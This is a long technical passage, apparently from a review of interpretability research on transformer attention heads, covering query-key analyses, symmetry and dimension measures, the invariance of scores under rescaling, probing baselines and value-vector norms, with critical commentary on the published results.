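Lee and colleagues applied the method to Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B, with two kinds of prompt. In the first, the model has to pick the items in a given category from a list. In Llama, $\Delta C$ had rank 1 for each of fruits, animals, vehicles, drinks and countries. Swapping keys along the five resulting directions shifted much of the attention to an item from the wrong category, far more than swapping them along five random directions did. Some of the attention didn't shift, so the heads must also compare something else.

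The rank of 1 is less informative than it looks. To find the fruit direction, the researchers used only prompts that ask for fruit, so the query is much the same each time. If its remaining variation is unrelated to the particular items in the list, then

$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}[q]\,\big(\mathbb{E}[k \mid \text{fruit}] - \mathbb{E}[k \mid \text{not fruit}]\big)^\top ,$$

which has rank 1 however the model represents fruit. The swaps are better evidence, because the set-up doesn't decide their result in advance.

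The second kind of prompt lists nine objects in nine boxes ("the jam is in box Z") and then asks which box holds one of them. A head could find the box by its place in the list or by the name of the object. In Llama, the comparison of places usually had rank 2 or 3, and the comparison of names had rank 9 or 10. These ranks are more informative because the query's place or object varied from prompt to prompt. They also levelled off as the researchers added more objects. Swapping either set of directions moved some of the attention, and swapping both moved most of it. Swapping the same number of random directions had almost no effect. The researchers also ran both kinds of swap in Qwen.

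Given the directions, one can split the query into a "place" part, a "name" part and a remainder, and calculate how much each adds to every score. In a worked example from Llama, some of the score remained unexplained, and the place part also added to the score of a wrong box, which would be hard to notice after softmax. If the two sets of directions overlap, the split depends on which part one removes first.

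Lee and colleagues chose heads by how well they attended to the right answer, not by layer. No first-layer head could do this on its own, because the query comes from the last token of the prompt, which in the first layer contains no information about which category or object the prompt asked for. The first layer would suit the method well for other properties. Its inputs are known, so one could hold the position exactly fixed in GPT-2, compare keys that often precede the querying token with keys of similar frequency that don't, and count how many dimensions head 7 uses to distinguish them. The method requires choosing the property first, so it can't reveal what head 11 does.

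### Writing a score as a sum over learned features

A dictionary of learned features removes the need to choose a property in advance. A sparse autoencoder approximates each vector in the residual stream as

$$x_i = h_0 + \sum_a f_a(i)\, d_a + \varepsilon_i ,$$

where $d_a$ is the direction of feature $a$, $f_a(i)$ is how active it is at position $i$, $h_0$ is a constant and $\varepsilon_i$ is whatever the dictionary misses. Putting this into the score gives

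$$s_{ij} = \sum_a \sum_b f_a(i)\, f_b(j)\; d_a^\top W_{QK}\, d_b \;+\; \text{terms containing } h_0 \text{ or } \varepsilon .$$

Kamath and colleagues call this a QK attribution. Each term in the double sum is the product of a query feature's activity, a key feature's activity, and how strongly the head's weights match the two. The researchers sort the terms by size and read the descriptions of the features in the largest ones.

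When the model first reads the name in the "Aunt Sally" prompt, a set of heads attends from "Sally" to "Aunt" and copies the information that the previous word was "Aunt". The largest terms in these heads' scores paired a "first name" feature in the query with a "title before a name" feature in the key, which responds to words like "Aunt" and "Mr.". On this account, the heads match a name with its title, which happens to be the previous word, although they would normally be classed as previous-token heads.

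That differs from the previous-token head in Gemma 7B's first layer, which attends one token back, apparently regardless of what the tokens are. But Kamath and colleagues left the effect of position out of their attribution, so it doesn't show how much Claude's heads differ from that one. If a text mentions both "Aunt Sally" and "Mr. Jones", the match between titles and first names doesn't distinguish Sally's title from Mr. Jones's. Kamath and colleagues expect position to matter here but leave the question open. Their experiment removing the aunt-or-uncle feature concerned the later heads, which attend from the second "Aunt" back to "Sally".

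In the later heads, a single score can contain several unrelated matches. With "Aunt Mary Sue" in the prompt, one term paired "Mary" in the query with "the token after Mary" in the key, and another paired aunt-or-uncle features in both. The cross terms between the two were weak, so the head needs at least two pairs of directions. The constant on the query side also interacted with features for names in general, so these heads favor names whatever the query.

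The researchers had to alter 3% to 10% of the model's heads to remove the effect of a match, apparently because heads in later layers start attending when earlier ones stop. When the researchers froze the attention of the other heads, they needed to alter fewer than half as many.

### An early head that joins years

In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) describe the clearest case of learned features in an early layer. One head in Claude 3.5 Haiku does three things. In years, which the tokenizer splits after the first digit, it attends from "776" back to "1". In long words, it attends from "ability" back to "interpret". It also attends from one line break to the previous one, which helps the model measure line width. The queries and keys form separate clusters for the three behaviours. The third behaviour relies on character-counting heads in the previous layer, so the head can't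 be in the first layer. But the first two look much like the detokenization that head 7 is thought to do in GPT-2.

In examples with years, the largest terms paired a key feature for the token "1" with a query feature for the particular three digits. When Luger and colleagues tried every year in the same sentence, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986, although these pairs correctly explain each match and suggest that the head treats all years from 1000 to 1999 alike. Neither the attributions nor the attention patterns had shown this limit. A list of feature pairs for individual examples therefore does not yet predict the head's behaviour on new ones.

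They also found that induction heads in early layers often match the exact token, while those in middle layers match more abstract features, such as the vowel sound at the end of a line of verse. If early heads mostly compare token identities, a dictionary adds less there than in later layers.

One head in the middle layers shows that a head can attend because two features fail to match. In sentences that list four cities from a country and one foreign city, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of its own in 98% of 185 cases. After the researchers subtracted what all countries or all cities share, the country's query had an average cosine of −0.47 with the keys of its own cities and about 0 with those of other cities. The same head also attended from "Ivory" (in "Ivory Coast") to an ordinary "a". Attribution with a dictionary of features traced this to a Zambia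 feature that an earlier head had copied to the position of the "a". Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" cut the attention from 0.87 to 0.08.

### Learning features from attention itself

Sparse autoencoders learn to reproduce the whole residual stream, much of which has no effect on where a given layer attends. In *Decomposing the QK circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Wynrow and Sharkey (2024) instead trained dictionaries on the attention weights for layers 2, 6 and 10 of GPT-2 small.

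The training has two steps. In the first, one dictionary produces the queries for all the heads in a layer and another produces the keys, each from up to 2,400 features. The main training target is the model's attention weights, so the dictionaries can ignore anything that softmax would wipe out. In the second step, each combination of query feature $a$, key feature $b$ and head $h$ receives a mask $m^h_{ab}$, and the score becomes

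$$s^h_{ij} = \sum_{a,b} f_a(i)\; m^h_{ab}\, M^h_{ab}\; g_b(j) ,$$

where $f$ and $g$ are the activities of the query and key features and $M^h_{ab}$ is how strongly head $h$ matches them. A penalty pushes the masks towards zero. The mask is necessary because a large $M^h_{ab}$ may belong to two features that never occur in the same text.

Masking left between 25,000 and 51,000 of almost 70 million combinations, and these produced attention weights close to the original ones. The reduction is partly an artefact, because 80% to 95% of the features had stopped activating during training. Among the features still active, masking removed 80% to 90% of the combinations. Replacing the model's attention weights with the reconstructed ones reduced its accuracy only slightly. However, Wynrow and Sharkey note that removing the attention pattern altogether also does relatively little harm, so this is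 a fairly weak test.

Layer 2, the earliest layer they studied, kept 144 query features and 524 key features, the most lopsided split of the three layers. The pairs they describe in detail come from layer 10. In one, a query feature for months matches a key feature for numbers that could be the day. Many other features and pairs made no sense to them, and they think the dictionaries could be better trained.

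One query feature was active on a large share of tokens, and one of its strongest matches was a key feature active only on the start-of-text marker. This match seems to make several heads attend to the marker when attending elsewhere would not be useful. A similar feature could act as the switch that detokenization needs. In GPT-2's first layer, it would have to appear in the term that compares the querying token with the key's position. That term is one of the smaller ones, so the first layer may lack this switch or use a different one.

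The six terms of Kamoda and colleagues already express each score in GPT-2's first layer as a sum over pairs of known vectors, without a learned dictionary. But the sum doesn't provide a set of shared features. It gives separate scores for " Albert" with " Einstein" and for "North" with " Korea", and doesn't show whether head 7 matches the two pairs along the same directions or has to store each pair separately.

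## Symmetry and effective dimension of queries and keys

Researchers can estimate how many dimensions head 7 uses to compare tokens without interpreting any single direction. This number helps show whether the head matches its word pairs along a few shared directions or many separate ones. Researchers can also measure whether a head gives two tokens the same score when their query and key roles are swapped. Both properties take little compute to calculate for every head in a model, but neither identifies what the head compares.

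### Scoring a pair both ways

Any QK matrix is the sum of a symmetric part $S$ and an antisymmetric part $T$:

$$W_{QK} = S + T, \qquad S = \tfrac12\big(W_{QK} + W_{QK}^\top\big), \qquad T = \tfrac12\big(W_{QK} - W_{QK}^\top\big).$$

$S$ adds the same amount to the score that "life" gives "wild" as to the score that "wild" gives "life". $T$ adds opposite amounts. The toy QK matrix whose only nonzero entry is 2 splits into

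$$S = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad T = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

When the first token queries the second, each part contributes 1, so the score is 2. When the second queries the first, the parts contribute 1 and −1, so the score is 0.

Since $x^\top T x = 0$ for every vector $x$, $T$ contributes nothing to a token's score with itself. The bright diagonal in first-layer head 1 of GPT-2 must therefore come from $S$. A preceding-token relation depends on $T$, because the scores for tokens $a$ and $b$ in the two orders differ by $2\,x_a^\top T x_b$.

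But a large $T$ doesn't necessarily mean that a head encodes order. A head that favours rare tokens regardless of the query gives " sap" a high score when the query is "the", and "the" a low score when the query is " sap". Its QK matrix is asymmetric even though it encodes no relation between the two tokens.

### Encoders and decoders

Saponati, Sager and colleagues (2025), in *The underlying structures of self-attention*, compared encoders, such as BERT, with decoders, such as GPT-2. Encoders learn to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides, while decoders learn to predict each token from the ones before it. The symmetry score is

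$$s = 2\,\frac{\lVert S\rVert^2 - \lVert T\rVert^2}{\lVert W_{QK}\rVert^2},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. It is positive when the symmetric part is larger and zero when the two are equal. The paper gives its range as −1 to 1, but the factor of 2 would make it −2 to 2, so the published values may need halving. Comparisons between models aren't affected.

The directionality score is

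$$d = \frac{r - c}{r + c}.$$

Here $r$ is the total length of the rows whose lengths exceed the average by more than a set number of standard deviations, and $c$ is the same total for columns. The columns correspond to the key, so a negative score means that a few entries of the key token's vector have an outsized influence.

| Model | Type | Median symmetry | Median directionality |
|---|---|---|---|
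| BERT-base | encoder | 0.51 | −0.08 |
| RoBERTa-base | encoder | 0.49 | −0.12 |
| ModernBERT-base | encoder | 0.18 | −0.04 |
| BERT-tiny | encoder | 0.77 | −0.79 |
| GPT-2 small | decoder | 0.15 | −0.58 |
| GPT-2 XL | decoder | 0.12 | −0.23 |
| Mistral-7B | decoder | 0.00 | −0.58 |

The difference in symmetry is clear, but directionality is less consistent. BERT-tiny, an encoder, has the most negative score of the language models tested, and the published list has two entries for Llama 3 8B, −0.65 and 0.01.

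Saponati and colleagues explain both patterns by the training objective. When token $j$ helps predict token $i$, training adds a multiple of $x_i x_j^\top$ to the QK matrix. If token $i$ also helps predict token $j$, training adds a multiple of the transpose, $x_j x_i^\top$. The sum is nearly symmetric when the two coefficients are similar. A decoder never predicts an earlier token from a later one, so its training doesn't add the second term.

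In an encoder, both terms appear only if both tokens are hidden, and training usually hides 15% to 30% of the text. Saponati and colleagues estimate that about a quarter of the updates are symmetric. In BERT's first layer, most hidden tokens have the same "mask" embedding, so these updates contain little information about the actual words. This might be one reason early encoder layers are less symmetric than late ones.

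The argument for long columns in decoders is weaker. It assumes that most tokens in the vocabulary serve as context more often than they are predicted. Each prediction pairs one context token with one predicted token, so the totals are equal, and a minority of tokens would have to be predicted more often than they serve as context. Saponati and colleagues don't report whether real text has this property.

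They also trained encoders that started with equal query and key matrices, which makes every QK matrix symmetric at the start. The 12-layer versions reached the ordinary model's final loss 35% sooner on one dataset, 20% sooner on another and no sooner on a third. This is only modest evidence that symmetry helps, because equal matrices also make every token's score with itself positive from the start, which could explain the speedup.

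The best evidence on early layers comes from 12-layer models that the team trained from scratch. The encoder's late layers became more symmetric than its early ones. In the decoder, hardly any layer became symmetric, the antisymmetric part was strongest in the middle layers, and directionality was highest in the late layers. The team plots these trends as curves but gives no number for the first layer.

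These scores also do not describe individual heads, because Saponati and colleagues add up the QK matrices of all the heads in a layer. The model never uses that sum, since softmax acts on each head separately. In GPT-2's first layer, the sum would mix head 1, a duplicate-token head, with head 7, which seems to prefer preceding tokens. For rotary models such as Mistral, the matrix describes only distance 0, where a token attends to itself.

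### Symmetry head by head

O'Desky avoids the first problem by measuring the symmetric share, $\lVert S\rVert^2 / \lVert W_{QK}\rVert^2$, of 9,512 individual heads in 14 decoders. For random query and key matrices, the expected share is $\tfrac12 + \tfrac1{2N}$, where $N$ is the length of a token vector. This is 0.5007 in GPT-2 small. Between 76% and 99% of heads exceed this baseline, depending on the model.

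Decoders therefore tend towards symmetry too, which the explanation from the training objective doesn't predict. O'Desky lists this result as unexplained. Part of the reason may be that matching a token with itself or similar tokens relies on the symmetric part and is useful whether attention is bidirectional or causal.

O'Desky also corrects a tempting interpretation of eigenvalues. A token vector along an eigenvector of $S$ gives itself a positive score if the eigenvalue is positive and a negative score if it is negative. Migliarini had found 33 negative eigenvalues among the 64 largest in one GPT-2 head and suggested that they caused the head's "self-suppressing" behaviour. O'Desky proves that a GPT-2 head has exactly 64 positive and 64 negative eigenvalues, except in degenerate cases. Leaving out biases, a token's score with itself is

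$$x^\top S x = q \cdot k = \tfrac14 \lVert q + k\rVert^2 - \tfrac14 \lVert q - k\rVert^2 ,$$

which is 64 squares with a plus sign and 64 with a minus sign. The equal counts follow from the way a head is built, and training affects only the sizes. By size, positive eigenvalues dominate in 37% of GPT-2 small's heads and negative ones in 29%, while the remaining 34% are balanced. The duplicate-token heads in the first layer probably belong to the positive group, but this would need checking.

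### Similar and dissimilar image patches

A head with a symmetric QK matrix doesn't necessarily match similar tokens. Pan, Philip and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Query-Key Interaction in Vision Transformers*, measured similarity separately in 16 models that process images. These models cut a picture into patches and treat each patch as a token. For each head, the researchers took the cosine between the two singular vectors in each pair and averaged the cosines, weighting each by its singular value:

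$$\bar c = \frac{\sum_k \sigma_k\,(u_k \cdot v_k)}{\sum_k \sigma_k} = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(W_{QK})}{\sum_k \sigma_k} .$$

The second form follows because the trace of $u_k v_k^\top$ is $u_k \cdot v_k$. The trace is also the sum of the eigenvalues of $S$, so $\bar c$ is high when the positive ones outweigh the negative ones. The matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

is perfectly symmetric, yet its $\bar c$ is 0, because it matches similar vectors along one axis and opposite vectors along the other.

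In most of the models, $\bar c$ was high in early layers and fell with depth, in some cases reaching zero in the middle layers. Attention on real images changed in a similar way. Pan and colleagues used 2,001 pictures that each show a group of similar objects and one odd one out. Patches attended mostly to objects of their own kind in early layers, but in deeper layers they attended more to the background and to the other kind of object.

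In SimMIM, a model trained to reconstruct hidden patches, attention to similar patches increased again in the last layers, but this increase disappeared after further training on classification. In several other models, attention to similar patches also increased again near the final layer.

The result for early layers leaves open what kind of similarity matters. Patches of one object are often close together, so they are similar in position as well as appearance. *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026) addresses this by separating position from content before splitting the query-key comparison into singular vectors. The early-layer result may also not carry over to text, where "Al" and "iens" form one word without being similar.

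### Spreading queries and narrowing keys

The rank of a head's queries is usually the full head dimension, even if most of their variation lies along a few directions. The participation ratio gives a softer count:

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\big(\sum_i \lambda_i\big)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2},$$

where the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, or the variances along its main axes. If $n$ directions vary equally and the others not at all, the ratio is $n$. Two variances of 1 give 2, while variances of 100 and 1 give $101^2/10{,}001 \approx 1.02$. (Xu used the same name for a related measure based on entropy.)

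O'Desky applies the ratio to QK matrices, using squared singular values instead of variances. The median over all 9,512 heads is 48.5, and fewer than 1% of heads fall below 2. Since the head dimensions range from 64 to 128, most QK matrices have many directions of substantial strength.

In *Query Expansion and Key Specialization in Transformer Attention Geometry*, Gupta, Nadkarni and colleagues (2026) instead measured queries and keys separately during training. They trained 36 small GPT-style models to predict text one character at a time, using three depths (4, 6 and 8 layers), three ways of initializing the query and key matrices, and four random seeds. Averaging over seeds left 54 trajectories, one for each layer in each combination of depth and initialization. The ratio grew for queries in 49 of them and shrank for keys in 50, and the gap between the two grew in all 54.

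Layers whose keys narrowed more also tended to develop sharper attention and a lower effective rank (another soft count of dimensions) in their matrix of query-key scores. To test whether the keys were responsible, Gupta and colleagues altered the training of 8-layer models, using five seeds. Every 100 steps, they either shrank the weaker singular values of the key matrix or reset all of them to their starting values. In other runs, they froze either the query matrix or the key matrix. In the table, higher entropy means more evenly spread attention.

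| Change during training | Effective rank of scores | Attention entropy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.71 | 2.19 |
| Shrink weaker key directions | 6.03 | 2.08 |
| Reset key singular values | 11.13 | 2.29 |
| Freeze keys | 10.83 | 2.60 |
| Freeze queries | 9.35 | 2.55 |

Gupta and colleagues conclude that key geometry controls how sharp attention is. The effects had the same direction across seeds, but they aren't specific to keys. Freezing the queries softened attention almost as much as freezing the keys, and nobody shrank the query matrix in the same way for comparison. Shrinking the weaker key directions also raised the standard deviation of the scores from 4.43 to 5.41, and larger differences between scores sharpen softmax by themselves.

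Gupta and colleagues fitted the same trend to six series of public checkpoints, and the gap grew in only one, Pythia-70M. In a GPT-2 small series, the gap grew during the first few percent of training and then shrank, so the growth seen in the small models may reflect only an early phase. The link between key dimension and both the rank of the scores and the sharpness of attention held in four of the six series.

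In the small models, early layers have higher attention entropy and a higher effective rank of scores than middle layers. This finding is about scores, so the following objection doesn't affect it.

### The same scores from different queries and keys

Multiplying the queries of a head by any invertible matrix $G$ and its keys by the inverse transpose of $G$ leaves every score unchanged:

$$(G q)\cdot(G^{-\top} k) = q^\top G^\top G^{-\top} k = q \cdot k .$$

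Suppose a head has two-dimensional queries with variances (1, 1) and keys with variances (100, 1). The participation ratios are 2 for the queries and 1.02 for the keys, so the queries look broad and the keys narrow. We can multiply the first query coordinate by 10 and divide the first key coordinate by 10.

| | Query variances | Key variances | Query ratio | Key ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | (1, 1) | (100, 1) | 2 | 1.02 |
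| After | (100, 1) | (1, 1) | 1.02 | 2 |

The gap has changed sign, but the head attends exactly as before. A difference between the two ratios alone therefore can't show that queries and keys have different roles in the comparison.

Gupta and colleagues point out that uniform growth can't explain their trend, because multiplying all the vectors by one number leaves the ratio unchanged. They acknowledge that they did not rule out uneven growth across directions, which the example uses. Their ratios also pool the four heads of each layer, so multiplying one head's queries by 10 and dividing its keys by 10 would change both pooled ratios, even though each rescaling is uniform within that head.

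### Which measures survive

Anything calculated from the QK matrix, the scores or the attention weights is unaffected by $G$, because $G$ cancels out. This includes the symmetry score, O'Desky's eigenvalues, the singular vectors that Pan and colleagues compared, and attention entropy. The directionality score is also unaffected by $G$, but it depends on the axes used for the residual stream, since rotating them changes which rows and columns are long.

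Most measures taken from queries or keys alone are unsafe, including the two participation ratios, the singular values of the key matrix, and the cosine between the query and key matrices. A linear probe on the keys is safe, apart from effects of regularization, because its weights can compensate for $G$. The contrastive covariance of Lee and colleagues changes from $\Delta C$ to $G\,\Delta C\,G^{-1}$. This preserves its exact rank but not its singular values, so the number of singular values needed to reach 99% of their total can change.

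One can still compare the query and key sides by mapping both back to the residual stream. The vector $W_{QK}^\top x_i$ contains everything about the querying token that affects its scores (biases aside), and $W_{QK}\, x_j$ does the same for the key token. Neither vector depends on $G$, so their participation ratios are properties of the query-key comparison itself. If token vectors varied equally in all directions, the two ratios would be equal. Any difference would show that real token vectors vary differently along the directions that affect scores on each side. Gupta and colleagues don't report these ratios.

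Rotary encoding removes most of the freedom but not all of it. The scores now contain a rotation $R_n$ for each distance $n$, and they stay the same at every distance only if

$$G^\top R_n = R_n G^\top \quad \text{for all } n .$$

Because each plane turns at its own speed, $G$ can't mix planes. Within a plane, it can only rotate all the vectors by one angle and scale them by one factor. For a head dimension of 64, $G$ therefore has 64 free parameters instead of 4,096. The swap in the example is impossible if both coordinates lie in the same plane. If they lie in different planes, scaling one plane up in the queries and down in the keys still changes both ratios. $G$ does not change the product of query and key lengths in a plane, which Barbero and colleagues used as a limit on that plane's contribution. Pythia-70M rotates only a quarter of each head's dimensions, so $G$ can still mix the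 other 48 freely.

### Why training may favour one version

Versions of a head with identical scores can still learn differently, because training updates the query and key matrices rather than their product. Let $\Gamma$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the QK matrix. A small step of plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ changes the product by about

$$\Delta W_{QK} = -\eta\,\big(W_Q^\top W_Q\,\Gamma + \Gamma\,W_K^\top W_K\big).$$

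Saponati and colleagues derive an update of this form. Both $W_Q^\top W_Q$ and $W_K^\top W_K$ depend on $G$, so two models with identical scores can have different scores after the next step.

Plain gradient descent also limits how far a head can drift from one version to another. With very small steps, it keeps the difference $W_Q W_Q^\top - W_K W_K^\top$ at its starting value, and ordinary weight decay shrinks it towards zero. A head that starts with this difference near zero therefore stays balanced, meaning that neither matrix is much larger than the other in any direction. In a balanced head, a gap between the participation ratios does reflect how tokens vary along the query-side and key-side directions.

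The trend that Gupta and colleagues found could therefore be real, and its consistency across seeds suggests that training favours some versions over others. But they used AdamW, an optimizer that adjusts the step size for each weight separately and so doesn't keep the difference constant. The starting point also mattered, since models that began with identical query and key matrices ended with an average alignment of 0.45 between them, compared with about 0.19 for the others, although their losses were almost the same.

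One could test this directly by rescaling each trained head into its balanced version, which leaves all its scores unchanged, and recalculating the 54 trajectories. If the gap still grows, uneven rescaling isn't the cause.

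## Whether a successful probe shows a mechanism

An attention head can score one token higher than another even if the model makes no use of the difference. Head 7 in the first layer of GPT-2 small gives " sap" a high score when the query is "iens", but this alone doesn't show that the model uses the head to combine the two tokens into "sapiens".

Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, take their account of mechanism from the philosophy of science. A mechanism consists of parts whose organized interactions produce the thing to be explained. X directly causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y, or its probability, while everything else stays fixed. A trained probe doesn't establish causation in this sense, because it shows only that someone could recover a piece of information from the model's vectors. Millière and Buckner compare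 this to throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. Someone with good enough equipment might work out the word from the ripples, even though the pond doesn't use it.

The analogy fits probes of the residual stream better than readings of attention scores, which have a known effect: they set the attention weights. But the particular pattern that a researcher finds in the scores may still make no difference to the output. Getting from the pattern to a mechanism takes five premises:

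1. The pattern beats a fair baseline.
2. It is in the score that the head really computes, with normalization, bias and position included.
3. It decides where the head attends in ordinary text, where other tokens compete.
4. The head moves information from the attended token, and later layers use it.
5. Changing the pattern changes what the model does.

### Control tasks and fair baselines

A trained probe may score well because it has learned the task from its labels. For example, most English words have one usual part of speech, so a probe that can recognize individual words can memorize the answers. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, assigned each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and used that label for every occurrence of the word. A probe can do well on this control task only by recognizing each word and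 memorizing its label. Their measure, selectivity, is the probe's accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones.

They tested probes on ELMo, an older language model that uses recurrent networks instead of attention.

| Vectors | Probe | Real labels (%) | Random labels (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo, layer 1 | linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | large hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
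| ELMo, layer 1 | small hidden layer | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | linear | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| Untrained network | linear | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |

The untrained network passes ELMo's word vectors through a recurrent network with random weights. It nearly matches ELMo on the real labels, so an accuracy of 96% is weak evidence of what ELMo learned from context. Layer 1 also has higher accuracy than layer 2 but lower selectivity. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from layer 1, which is closer to the word vectors. A transformer's first attention layer is an extreme case, since its inputs are the embeddings themselves.

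For grammatical relations, "Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks" uses a made-up rule that attaches every occurrence of a word to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last, chosen at random for each distinct word. A probe with a hidden layer learned this rule slightly better than it learned real English grammar. For the bilinear probe, which has the same form as an attention score, the paper's results table lists a selectivity of 6.6, but its text gives 16.7, which is the figure for a version trained with dropout.

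The main objection to control tasks is that a vector that identifies a word already contains all the information needed to predict its random label. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74.48% on random parts of speech, less than 20 points below its score on real ones. By selectivity, it was the worst of the probes compared, although another test had suggested the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) adds that pure memorization is the best way to solve a control task, because a word's random label never changes, even for a word like "love" that can be a noun or a verb.

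These objections show that a control task rules out only one shortcut. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) therefore goes too far in taking high selectivity to show that the vectors encode the property. A probe for determiners, for example, could do better than one trained on random labels partly because determiners are very common words.

The best control tests for the shortcut a probe is most likely to use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching in a vector from a model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed. Vectors from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control therefore shuffles the labels among vectors from the same position. All 50 probes in the main comparison beat this control, by an average AUROC margin of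 0.28 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B. A similar control for a first-layer head would shuffle labels among token pairs at the same distance, or among keys of similar frequency.

Frequency needs the most care in early layers. In *Don't Read Everything*, Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) hid a sentence such as "the secret password is FLAMINGO47" among about 120 unrelated ones and asked the model for the password. They tested whether the keys of the password tokens point away from the 16 directions along which the prompt's keys vary most. In all 36 layers of Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the password keys had less of their variation in those directions than the other keys did, by an average of 11 percentage points. The gap was largest in the earliest layers.

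But early keys stay close to the token embeddings, and Le and colleagues point out that any rare token would stand apart there, even if the question weren't about it. Their comparison also favours this result. They kept only the hidden tokens that appear at most twice in the prompt and compared them with all the filler tokens, many of which repeat. Repeated tokens contribute more to the overall variation, so the main directions tend to align with them. Le and colleagues consider the middle layers a better test, and the gap shrinks to about 5 points there. Hiding an equally rare word that isn't in the question would show how much of the gap is due to rarity.

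An advantage of weight readings is that they involve no training, so they can't memorize labels. When first-layer head 1 gives "time" its highest score for "time", that score is computed from the weights without a fitted classifier. However, someone still chooses which pairs to show and what to call the pattern, so weight readings need baselines too.

### The score the head really computes

A probe can outperform every baseline and still describe a comparison that the head doesn't make. For example, a trained bilinear probe can find subjects in a head that attends more to objects. Even the dimension of the keys can change without changing any score, because rescaling the queries can cancel the effect.

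This objection can be fully answered in GPT-2's first layer, because the six terms of Kamoda and colleagues add up to everything in the score that affects attention. We can therefore check whether a pattern in the token term remains when the other terms are included. In later layers the inputs depend on the text, so the check requires running the model.

The choice of which weights to read also matters. In *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-style models whose query and key matrices kept their random starting values while all the other weights were trained. They compared these with standard models and with their own design, MixiT, in which the attention pattern is random and does not depend on the text.

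| Task | Standard | Frozen query and key matrices | Random attention pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval from a list (% correct) | 100 | 97.0 | 11.2 |
| Chained retrieval (% correct) | 99.99 | 96.7 | 48.6 |
| Sentiment of reviews (% correct) | 90.6 | 90.9 | 92.6 |
| Wikipedia (log perplexity) | 2.78 | 3.07 | 3.73 |
| Educational web pages (log perplexity) | 3.05 | 3.16 | 4.08 |

In the retrieval task, the model is given up to 30 pairs of tokens, then the first token of one pair, and has to produce the second token of that pair. Dong and colleagues show how a model with frozen query and key matrices solves one example. A first-layer head attends to the previous token, and a second-layer induction head uses the first head's output to find the answer.

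This is possible because the score $x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j$ depends on the token vectors as well as the QK matrix. Training can adjust the embeddings and the output of earlier layers until a frozen random $W_{QK}$ gives useful scores. Dong and colleagues also prove that one layer with frozen random query and key matrices can approximate any continuous causal function with compact support, although the theorem doesn't give the required layer size.

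A head can therefore do something quite specific even though its QK matrix, taken alone, is random. Measures of that matrix, such as symmetry or the spread of singular values, would show nothing unusual. The full table $W_E^\top W_{QK} W_E$ could still reveal a token match, because it includes the trained embeddings.

In GPT-2, training could adjust both the embeddings and the QK matrices, so the experiment doesn't show that learned queries and keys are unimportant there. It also doesn't show that any attention pattern is sufficient, since MixiT fails at retrieval. Dong and colleagues call the frozen models competitive at language modelling, which is a little generous. If the logarithms are natural, the frozen models' perplexity is about 34% higher than the standard model's on Wikipedia and 12% higher on the web pages.

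Randomizing the query and key matrices of a trained model gives a fair baseline, because the rest of the model can't adjust to the change. If the matrices are instead kept random while the rest of the model trains, the result is not a neutral baseline, because the model may contain real mechanisms.

### Competition in ordinary text

A match in the weights may rarely affect attention. The matching token may be absent, or other tokens may outscore it. Suppose 100 tokens have equal scores and a match raises one token's score by 1 after scaling. That token's attention weight rises from 1% to only 2.7%. In ordinary text, nearby tokens, duplicates and the first token can also draw attention away from the matching token.

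This objection is easy to answer with data. Researchers can run the model on ordinary text, find the places where a matching token is available, and count how often that token gets the most attention. They should also check where the head attends when there is no match. If they explain only cases of strong attention, they will miss cases where the same match was present but the head ignored it. For example, Luger and colleagues could explain each match between "1" and the rest of a year, but the head stopped attending strongly after 1986.

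The choice of text matters too. Duplicate matching is important when a sentence mentions John twice and the model has to supply the other name, but it may be less important in most sentences.

### What the head moves

An attention weight shows how strongly a head draws on a token, but not how much it gets from it. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, write a head's output as

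$$y_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\, f(x_j), \qquad f(x) = W_O\,(W_V x + b_V),$$

and measure the length of each weighted vector, $\lVert a_{ij} f(x_j)\rVert$. A token with a weight of 0.9 and a vector of length 0.1 contributes only 0.09. Another with a weight of 0.1 and a vector of length 2 contributes 0.2, more than twice as much.

They applied this to BERT on 992 passages from Wikipedia. BERT's heads give very large attention weights to the separator token that marks the end of a passage, and Clark and colleagues had suspected that a head attends there when there is nothing useful to collect. The lengths support this. For separators, the attention weight and the length of $f(x)$ have a rank correlation of −0.69, so heads that attend more to separators tend to take shorter vectors from them. The effect is weaker for commas and full stops.

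Common words also contribute less in BERT, again because of their vectors. Averaged over all heads, the length of $f(x)$ has a rank correlation of 0.75 with how rare a word is, while the attention weight has a correlation of 0.06. Looking only at queries and keys would therefore miss most of BERT's preference for rare words. In GPT-2, by contrast, first-layer head 7 gives rarer tokens higher scores.

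The length of a vector can show that a head moves very little, but not that the model uses what the head moves. A long vector may be nearly the same for every token and so carry little information. Two vectors can cancel when the head adds them, and later layers may not read the direction in which a vector points. To show that the model uses a head's output, researchers have to follow that output to a particular later component, as Wang and colleagues did for the duplicate-token heads.

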